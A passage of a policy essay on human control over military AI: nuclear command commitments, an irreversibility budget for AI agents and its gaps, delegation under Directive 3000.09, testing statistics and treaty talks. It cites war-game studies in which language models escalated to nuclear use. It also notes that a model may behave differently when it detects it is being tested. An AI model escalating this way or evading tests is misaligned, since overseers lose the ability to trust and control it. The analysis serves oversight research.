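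In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes the work of telling the president what is happening. When Biden met President Xi Jinping of China in November 2024, the two affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That covers the decision itself, but an AI system could still produce the warning or the list of options that leaders rely on to make it.

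Congress stated a policy in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year that AI should not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The policy covers what happens after the president decides, so it protects the launch procedure more clearly than the information used to make the decision.

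In May 2026, the Trump administration reaffirmed the American position in its national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both in informing the president's decisions and in executing them. The new wording adds "in all cases" to the 2022 version but drops "all actions critical to". On a strict reading, one person anywhere in the chain might satisfy it, whereas the 2022 wording seemed to require a person at every critical step. Nothing suggests that the administration intended this change, and the Arms Control Association treats the policy as unchanged.

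India and Russia also restated their positions in 2026. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Russia said in its report to the treaty conference that human judgement plays a decisive role. Russia has nevertheless opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define it. As of July, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

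In a related criticism, the American army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute to a decision. It covers both an officer who spends an hour comparing sources and one who presses a button every few seconds. The commitments show that nuclear powers accept a human check in principle, even while they compete over AI, but they do not establish that the check would catch an error.

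### An irreversibility budget for AI agents

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a check designed for military AI agents. Every tool call, meaning each use an agent makes of a piece of software, receives an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting a weapons release authorisation scores 1. The scores of the calls already made add up to a running total:

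*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ)

Here ι(*a*ₜ) is the score of call number *t*. A commander sets a budget for the mission, and when the total score reaches that budget, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. Groups of agents also share a budget, so that they cannot do great damage together while each stays within its own limit.

Sahoo designed the budget for agents that commit their side gradually, through calls that are each minor and authorised. An agent might reposition a drone, share an assessment and move a second unit, until its side can no longer easily back out. People reviewing one call at a time could easily miss this, but fifty calls scored 0.1 each would use up a budget of 5 and halt the agent.

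A budget does much less against concentrated harm. In Sahoo's worked example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing, each with a budget of 5. If an armed agent had the same budget, a single weapons release would leave four-fifths of it and trigger no pause. The framework's other safeguards would not stop the agent either. Sahoo uses six measures of human control, including the share of the budget left, and the lowest determines how much freedom the agent keeps. If the other five stayed high, the first two releases would lead only to closer monitoring, and the agent would lose the freedom to take irreversible actions only after the third.

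Even if the commander set a budget of 1 for an armed mission, instead of the 5 that Sahoo uses as an example, the agent would pause only after the release, because the total counts only calls it has already made. A budget of zero would stop the agent before it did anything, including reading a database. The system could instead add the next call's score to the total before the agent makes the call, and require approval for any single call above a certain score, however much of the budget is left.

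Sahoo's partial reply is to require the agent to show the operator its planned sequence of calls and how much of the budget they would use, so that a person can step in beforehand. An operator who sees a weapons release in the plan could stop it, but the agent does not have to wait for an answer. This makes the requirement a form of supervision rather than a gate, because the operator has to notice the release, judge it and intervene in time. The agent may also change its plan after the operator has looked at it.

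The framework already has a better rule for this, which requires the agent to get explicit authorisation for each action when the measure of human control falls below 0.4. Applying that rule to decisive acts from the start of a mission would provide the missing check. Sahoo goes further and calls for a ban on agentic autonomy in nuclear decisions.

Scoring would remain difficult because the same tool call can deserve very different scores, depending for example on whether a backup exists. Sahoo wants the classification to consider how many people or systems an action affects and how urgently someone would need to reverse it, but the scale stops at 1. Releasing one small munition at an empty vehicle and a salvo at a town could therefore both receive the top score. That is acceptable if the score is used only to decide whether the agent needs approval, but misleading if commanders read the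 total as a measure of harm.

### Authorised acts based on false information

A lock can confirm that an order is genuine, but not that the reasons for it are true. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) notes that nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully prevent a nuclear strike once the president orders it. Warning systems have produced false alarms before. If the president ordered a strike because of one, the codes would authenticate the order and the two-person crews would carry it out. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a correction even a minute later would be too late.

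AI agents make this objection more serious because an agent can both request an act and supply the information used to approve it. Suppose an agent misidentifies a building and sends a target summary to an officer, who approves the strike. The missile hits the wrong building, even though the gate worked as designed and recorded a valid approval from a qualified person.

Defenders of prior checks can answer that this calls for a better check. The fuze standard requires two safety features to respond to different environments, and a check could similarly require the officer to use different evidence from the agent's. An officer who reads only the agent's summary adds little protection, since one error can mislead both. The officer might notice the school by looking at recent imagery that the agent did not select, or by asking someone who knows the area. This still fails if every source relies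 on the same outdated map, and it takes time and staff that a busy headquarters may not have.

More time would also help. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, argues that launching nuclear weapons while under attack is dangerous and that an option to respond later would make everyone safer. A president with that option could wait to see whether the reported missiles were real. Waiting is credible only if enough weapons, communications and leaders would survive a first strike, so the option requires a country to pay for forces that can absorb one. For conventional strikes, a commander can often gain time more cheaply, for example by keeping a building under observation before attacking it.

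### Failing to act when needed

Every additional lock can also stay shut when it should open. Suppose two independent locks each open wrongly once in 1,000 times and stay shut wrongly just as often. Requiring both to open cuts the chance of a wrong opening from one in 1,000 to one in a million, but only doubles the chance of blocking a proper order, to about one in 500. This tradeoff is the best argument for locks in series, and it explains how a nuclear weapon can be both very safe and fairly reliable.

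Human approvers would gain less. If each of two officers independently misses 10 percent of wrong strikes and rejects 5 percent of sound ones, the pair lets through 1 percent of the wrong strikes and rejects almost 10 percent of the sound ones. Nuclear locks also have an easier task, because they hardly ever need to open. Feaver and Geers point out that, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US military has prepared for nuclear war without fighting one. In the campaign against Iran, by contrast, the military struck more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If all those strikes had been sound, rejecting 5 percent of them would have stopped more than 100.

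A rough formula shows when a check is still worth having. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed act is harmful, *H* the harm it would do and *V* the value of carrying out a sound act. If the check stops a share *s* of the harmful acts and wrongly blocks a share *b* of the sound ones, it does more good than harm when:

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *V*

Suppose one proposed act in 1,000 is harmful, the check stops 90 percent of harmful acts, and a harmful act does 1,000 times as much harm as a sound act does good. The check is then worth having even if it blocks up to about 90 percent of sound acts. If only one act in 100,000 is harmful, the check is worth having only if it blocks no more than about 0.9 percent of sound acts. When a ship is defending itself against an incoming missile, the harm from a harmful act and the benefit of a sound one might be roughly equal, since failing to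 fire could kill as many people as firing at an airliner. If one act in 1,000 is harmful in that case, the check must let through more than 99.9 percent of sound acts to be worth having.

The formula also applies to delay. A check that takes longer than the decision window blocks every sound act, so *b* becomes 1. Nuclear planners faced an extreme version of this problem, because an attack might kill the president or cut communications with commanders in the field. Giving commanders permission in advance could solve it, but Feaver and Geers note that they must then already have everything needed to launch, and coded locks must not prevent them from launching. Such a commander could also make an unauthorised order look authorised. Arceneaux argues that giving lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endangers stability.

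Feaver and Geers do not expect the dilemma to apply to cyber operations in quite the same way, because cyber operations do not threaten a country's existence and their effects are often temporary. Failing to act in time therefore usually does less harm than it would in a nuclear war, so a check that is sometimes too slow is easier to accept. Some network commands do lasting damage, though, and a network's defenders may have only moments to respond to an attack.

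The case for a prior check is strongest when the side taking the action chooses its timing. A planned strike on a building can usually wait an hour for someone to look again, unless the target is about to move. But when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship, requiring the crew to check before defending the ship might get them killed.

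## The case for delegating the act within limits set beforehand

Supporters of delegated authority start with the example of a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. If an officer has to approve each shot, and approval takes longer than the time available, the missile hits the ship while the officer is still deciding. Supporters therefore want people to use their judgement before the attack, by choosing where a weapon may operate, for how long, against what type of target and under which rules. Once someone activates the weapon, it acts alone within those limits.

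The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives two more reasons for autonomous weapons. They could keep working where an enemy jams communications and no approval can get through. Senior officials have also said that competitors may compel the United States to develop such weapons by developing their own.

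Some official arguments for speed concern how quickly the military adopts AI rather than how quickly someone must decide to fire. In a January speech quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was complaining about committees that take months or years to approve new technology. An attack that lasts seconds is a reason to delegate the decision to fire, but not to test the weapon less, because testing happens long before the attack.

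In a 28 September memo on drone defences, Hegseth also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo speeds up approvals for getting equipment to troops but does not change the rules for using it.

### How limits work as an earlier check

When a commander approves a set of limits rather than a single strike, the approval is a check on every strike the limits allow. The commander knows less about each strike than an officer who looks at them one by one, but has much more time. Someone planning a day ahead can mark the schools and hospitals on a map, ask a lawyer and arrange for civilians to stay away, which an officer with ten seconds to decide cannot do.

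Suppose a commander places an air defence battery near a port. Civil aircraft enter its zone at a rate of λ per hour, the battery is active for *T* hours, and it mistakes a civil aircraft for a target and fires with probability *f*. The expected number of civil aircraft it fires at is:

λ × *T* × *f*

If two civil aircraft enter the zone every hour and *f* is 1 in 10,000, two hours of operation give an expected 0.0004 mistaken engagements. Leaving the battery active for a 30-day month raises this to 0.144, or about a one in seven chance of firing at a civil aircraft. If the authorities close the airspace, so that only one aircraft strays in every 100 hours, the figure for the month falls to 0.0007 because the battery has far fewer opportunities to make a mistake, even though it is no better at recognising aircraft.

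A cap on the number of shots limits the worst case. If the battery has to stop for approval after four missiles, no software failure, however severe, can cause it to fire a fifth without that approval.

Some limits are much easier to enforce than others.

| Limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A position reading | The enemy feeds the weapon a false position |
| Duration | A clock | Civilians arrive before the time runs out |
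| Number of shots | A counter | Several weapons each keep their own count |
| Type of target | Recognition software | The software mistakes a civilian object for a target |
| Behaviour of the target, such as speed or heading | Sensors | A civilian object behaves the same way |

Limits on area, duration and number of shots are more dependable than limits on target type, provided that the weapon or agent cannot change them. A clock or counter can be simple and separate from the software that chooses targets, like a lock in a fuze. A limit on target type usually depends on the software whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. For example, a commander who permits attacks only on tanks still relies on the weapon to identify tanks correctly.

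Approval also becomes less reliable with time. If there is a 1 percent chance each hour that civilians move into an area without the commander learning of it, the chance is about 2 percent over two hours but just over 50 percent over three days. A short permission that the commander must renew is therefore safer than a long one, although each renewal takes the commander's attention and needs a working communications link.

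Manheim and Homewood object that nobody can design adequate limits once the context shifts or nothing constrains the scope of action. This applies less to a battery guarding one stretch of sea against fast missiles, which does a narrow job in surroundings its designers can study. It applies more to an AI agent instructed to disrupt an enemy's supply lines, because the agent could do so in countless ways and the commander would have to think of the unacceptable ones in advance.

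### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already allows a commander to delegate in this way. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, contrary to many news reports.

The central requirement is that designers make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Exercising judgement means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and determining that its use will follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. It does not require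 manual control. A commander could therefore meet the requirement by setting careful limits before activating an autonomous weapon, without seeing any of its targets.

The flexibility lets one rule cover both a ship's last line of defence and a bombing planned for weeks, but it also makes a breach hard to identify. Two officers who disagree about whether a three-day permission involved enough judgement cannot resolve the disagreement from the phrase alone.

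In practice, the directive constrains weapons mostly through its other requirements. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or prompt the operator for further input. Any change to how the system operates, including one from machine learning, requires testing it again.

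Covered weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval must come from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. These reviews are also checks before execution, but they come years before any particular act, and one approval may cover thousands of weapons.

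The deputy secretary of defence can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Earlier acts require it to notify Congress within 30 days of a change to the directive and, until the end of 2029, to report yearly on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. None of these laws gives Congress a vote on a particular weapon.

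The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so an agent that proposes targets to an officer may never go through the senior review, even if the officer accepts nearly all of them.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the weapons that the directive classes as autonomous have no person in the loop in the usual sense, so the official was either using the phrase more loosely or describing current practice.

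### The changes of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews of the directive. The update is meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to remove the senior review or the testing requirements, but its first policy aim is to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

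It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to follow a system's actions and their results, and correct the system when necessary. That is a reasonable standard for the agent that misfiles logistics records. For a missile, it could amount to oversight after the fact, since someone who watches the missile hit the wrong building and then retrains the system would meet that standard. A revised directive would need a stronger requirement for irreversible actions, such as the current rule that a weapon must break off or ask for input when it cannot stay within its limits.

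A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to object to the pace. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). This gives an enemy a reason to cause such an incident deliberately, by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon fielded too quickly. The danger is particularly relevant to delegated authority, because an enemy who learns the limits can try to make a civilian object fit them.

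The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal, had warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise such directives without approval from Congress. The 30-day notice rule should at least prevent the Pentagon from keeping a revision secret from the defence committees.

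The targeting doctrine changed with even less publicity. Bloomberg revealed the April revision only on 25 June, and the only edition available to the public dates from 2018. NDTV quotes the revision's passage on completely autonomous systems and its prediction that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The revision acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. The passages on full autonomy are in a chapter about the future, so they show what military planners are preparing for and do not authorise any weapon.

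Congress has considered writing some of the limits into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for the 2027 fiscal year. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and tried to define what human judgement requires. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or terminate its operation, and a fail-safe would have to enable manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not include a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

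The requirement for supervision and manual control could conflict with one of the main reasons for delegating, which is to let a drone keep operating when an enemy jams its link. Nobody can supervise the drone or take control of it then, so a strict reading of the text would keep autonomous weapons out of areas where links are jammed. A looser reading might accept a drone that goes home or shuts down when it loses contact, which is safe but gives up the military benefit.

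The House version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department. It passed by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate bill stalled when a vote to take it up failed on 14 July, and by mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress under Democratic control starts again. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee largely based its provisions, is in line to chair the committee.

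The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would increase the demand for delegation. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and the memo that Vincent obtained describes its purpose partly as building cheap unmanned forces that can grow quickly. An officer who could approve each attack by ten drones could not do so for ten thousand, and hiring enough approvers would remove some of the savings. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass legislation for the command, which may matter because Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as uncertain.

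### How much testing can establish

Testing matters more under delegation than under a prior check, because nobody looks at the individual act before it happens. The statistical bound used in earlier sections gives the amount of testing needed.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers ask how large *p* could be while still leaving at least a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

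*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the highest plausible failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

At 100 live trials a day, the three million failure-free trials in the last row would take 82 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

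Simulation is much faster, but it establishes only how the system performs in the simulator. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If testers run 1,000 different scenarios 3,000 times each, and the system's mistakes depend on the scenario, they have three million results but only about 1,000 independent ones, which support a failure rate of 3 in 1,000.

A weapon's average error rate is a poor guide to its performance in war, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which it fails. A weapon that misidentifies one object in a million on average might misidentify every vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof, and an enemy who discovers the pattern will use it.

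The directive calls for new tests when the system's operation changes, and a clean record from the previous version may be weak evidence about its replacement. Developers of frontier models release new versions every few months, so no version would stay in use long enough to collect millions of live trials. A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it detected this in every trial, even three million clean results would not establish an upper limit on its rate of harmful behaviour in the field.

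Supporters of delegation have a good answer to part of this. Limits reduce how reliable the weapon has to be. Suppose the commander of the battery near the port wants less than a 1 percent chance of firing at a civil aircraft in a month. If the airspace is open, 1,440 aircraft pass through, so *f* has to be below about 1 in 144,000, and showing that takes 432,000 clean trials. If the airspace is closed, about seven stray in, so *f* only has to be below 1 in 720, and showing that takes about 2,200 clean trials, which a military could realistically carry out.

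The calculation assumes that the battery recognises stray aircraft as reliably as it recognises others. It may not, because an aircraft that enters a closed zone may have a broken radio or a switched-off transponder, and the battery may use signals from that equipment to recognise civil aircraft. Testers would therefore need to concentrate on strays rather than ordinary traffic.

It is also unclear who would do the testing. The Senate draft assigns much of it to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Under NSPM-11, intelligence and defence officials are to provide standard methods for testing AI systems, but their deadline was 3 October, a month after the new directive was due.

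### Language models in simulated wars

Counting trials works best for narrow tasks such as recognising an aircraft. If a military delegated broader choices to an AI agent, such as how strongly to respond to an attack, testers would also need to know whether the agent tends to escalate. Researchers have studied this by having language models play war games.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The study tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases a model used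 nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models in a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing.

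In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when there was no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Testers who ran only open-ended games could have concluded that it was safe. A military that delegates because there is little time should test agents under the same time pressure they will face in use.

Neither study shows how often an agent would escalate in a real conflict. The models may have treated the exercise as fiction, in which a nuclear exchange adds drama without causing real deaths. Their behaviour also depends on their instructions and the actions available to them, and they cannot use nuclear weapons if that option is not on the list. Without human players in the same game under the same rules, it is hard to tell whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

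Twenty-one games are enough to show that these models will use nuclear weapons in this game. But if a model played ten games without using any, the true share of games in which it would use them could still plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Studies this small can therefore give a military a reason not to delegate a decision, but they cannot show that delegating it is safe.

### Whether commanders can answer for delegated acts

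Supporters of delegation say that a person remains responsible, because a commander chose the limits and activated the weapon. Under the new targeting doctrine, "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS also named the human operator among those responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

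A commander's responsibility is clearest when the commander breaks a rule, for example by activating a weapon in an area full of civilians or leaving it on after the permission expires. A military can punish such a commander even if nobody dies, as with Shavell's penalty for the dangerous act itself. Responsibility is harder to assign when a commander set sensible limits for a weapon that had passed its tests, and the weapon still hit a school. The commander may have done nothing wrong, and the fault may lie with a designer, a tester or the officials who approved the weapon. Holding the commander responsible anyway would give other commanders a reason to be careful about delegating, but it might also punish people for errors they could not have foreseen.

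NSPM-11 does little to settle who is accountable for a mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon. In its section on accountability, the White House makes commanders answerable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not address such strikes.

A responsible commander also needs to know how well the weapon works and whether it has started to fail. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. According to the review, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

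KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The last answer is the most worrying for delegated authority because tests cannot rule out rare faults. A commander depends on monitoring to learn that a weapon has begun to make mistakes and to withdraw permission before it makes more.

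The office in charge of these principles is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

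These findings are limited evidence about weapons. Ten projects are a small part of 378, some were at an early stage, and a team that identifies risks may be doing its job well. The principles come from a memo separate from Directive 3000.09, so the findings do not show that any weapon skipped the directive's tests or senior review. They do suggest that the Pentagon has been slow to build the oversight its officials cite when they say delegation is safe.

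Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members will decide when to use AI systems, so they need to understand the systems' limits and recognise when delegating would be inappropriate. Training could help, but commanders can learn only about weaknesses that testers have already found.

### Human error and the cost of delay

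Supporters' main reply to all these doubts is that people make mistakes too. In 2003, for example, Patriot air defence batteries with human crews shot down friendly aircraft. In a March 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated functions for identifying, tracking and engaging targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If so, requiring a weapon to reach an error rate of one in a million before use could lead to more deaths, because the people it would replace make errors far more often. About 3,000 trials without an error are enough to show that a weapon is better than a person who errs once in 1,000 decisions, as long as the trials resemble the decisions that person faces.

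Waiting for human approval can also kill people. Suppose a fleet faces 100 missiles during a war, and each one that gets through kills 20 sailors. If officers approve every shot, the fleet never fires at an airliner, but some approvals come too late, and ten missiles get through and kill 200 sailors. If the ships fire on their own, only two missiles get through and kill 40 sailors, but the ships also shoot down an airliner with 200 people on board, which brings the total to 240 deaths. If the fleet keeps airliners away, so that the chance of shooting one down is only 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths from delegation falls to 42. In this example, delegation saves more lives than human approval only when the right limits are in place.

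The same reasoning favours human approval for most planned strikes, where an hour's delay does little harm. A military might still want to delegate such strikes to keep up the pace of a campaign like the one against Iran. But this argument is weaker than the one from self-defence, because slowing a campaign gives up only some military advantage, whereas a ship that fires too late at a missile can be sunk. A military can also speed up a campaign by adding approvers, which would not make a single approval fast enough to stop a missile.

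The comparison with human error also depends on the time and tools the person has. An officer with ten seconds and a blurred screen may well do worse than a machine, but an officer with an hour and an automated assistant might do better than either alone. After a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, several targeting experts described by NDTV suggested that software could automatically compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. In their proposal, AI helps a person check each strike, so the accuracy of machines is not always a reason to remove the person.

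Delegation itself also creates some of the time pressure. If one side lets its weapons fire without approval, its opponent has less time to respond and more reason to do the same, and each can then truthfully say that the other left it no choice. Supporters can answer that no country can stop this alone, and that a country may lose if it keeps slow approvals while its rivals automate. An agreement between the rivals could ease the pressure, but each would need a way to verify that the other's weapons still wait for a person. As with the drones that can already fly a whole mission by themselves, weapons that wait and weapons that don't may differ only in their orders, which an outsider cannot see.

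## The case for keeping AI agents away from the means to act

People who want to keep AI agents away from weapons altogether would rather not depend on a commander to foresee the situation when setting limits, or on an approver to notice an error before each act. Testers cannot measure *p*, an agent's propensity to attempt harmful acts, well enough to rule out rare attempts, and even one that succeeds may be irreversible. The dependable way to bound the risk is therefore to limit *q*, the chance that an attempt takes effect, which is zero if the agent has no path to the weapon or destructive tool.

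Governments can try to keep AI agents away from the means to act by banning a class of weapons. A company can forbid certain uses of its model in a contract or usage policy. Engineers can separate the model from the weapons so that it produces only advice, which no system can execute.

| Form | Whom or what it constrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a class of weapons | States that join the treaty | AI advice on targets, and probably network commands |
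| Limit in a contract or policy | The customers of one company | The same use of another company's model |
| Technical separation | The connections between the model and other systems | A person acting on bad advice |

### What a ban would cover

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its March position paper defines them much as the Pentagon does (ICRC, 2026). Once someone activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

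Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the ICRC seeks bans on two categories of autonomous weapons: those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict, and those that directly target people. An ICRC working paper (2026) would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A school occupied by soldiers would not qualify, because it is a military target only through its current use. The ICRC argues that weapons aimed at people could attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police might use them, although human rights law allows such force only as a last resort.

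These rules would probably still allow a ship to defend itself automatically against missiles, which is the best example in favour of delegation. The ban on unpredictable weapons could be a bigger obstacle for a weapon directed by a language model, because the model's developers often cannot predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. How much bigger would depend on how the treaty defined adequate prediction.

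A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover an agent that only recommends targets. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) distinguishes autonomous weapons from software that helps people identify targets, such as the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel. The ban probably would not cover a destructive network command either, because the UN talks concern conventional weapons. It would, however, cover some weapons that contain no AI, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

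### The 2026 talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none is specifically about autonomous weapons. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements that a future instrument on autonomous weapons could contain, but did not decide whether it should be legally binding. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that day that diplomats were unsure the talks would produce international rules. In October, 163 states supported a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in *UN sees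 progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

The convention's members began their five-yearly review conference on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

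The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Members agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The experts can still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

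ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) identifies Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and their opposition as the main reason for the deadlock. The Associated Press reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. Opponents can point out that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The United States has also promoted a political declaration calling for appropriate human judgement, testing and accountability, but it creates no new legal obligations.

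The US government has a lot of money at stake. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a report that the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the opponents' consent, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. But it would not bind countries that refused to join, which might include the largest makers of autonomous weapons.

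### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

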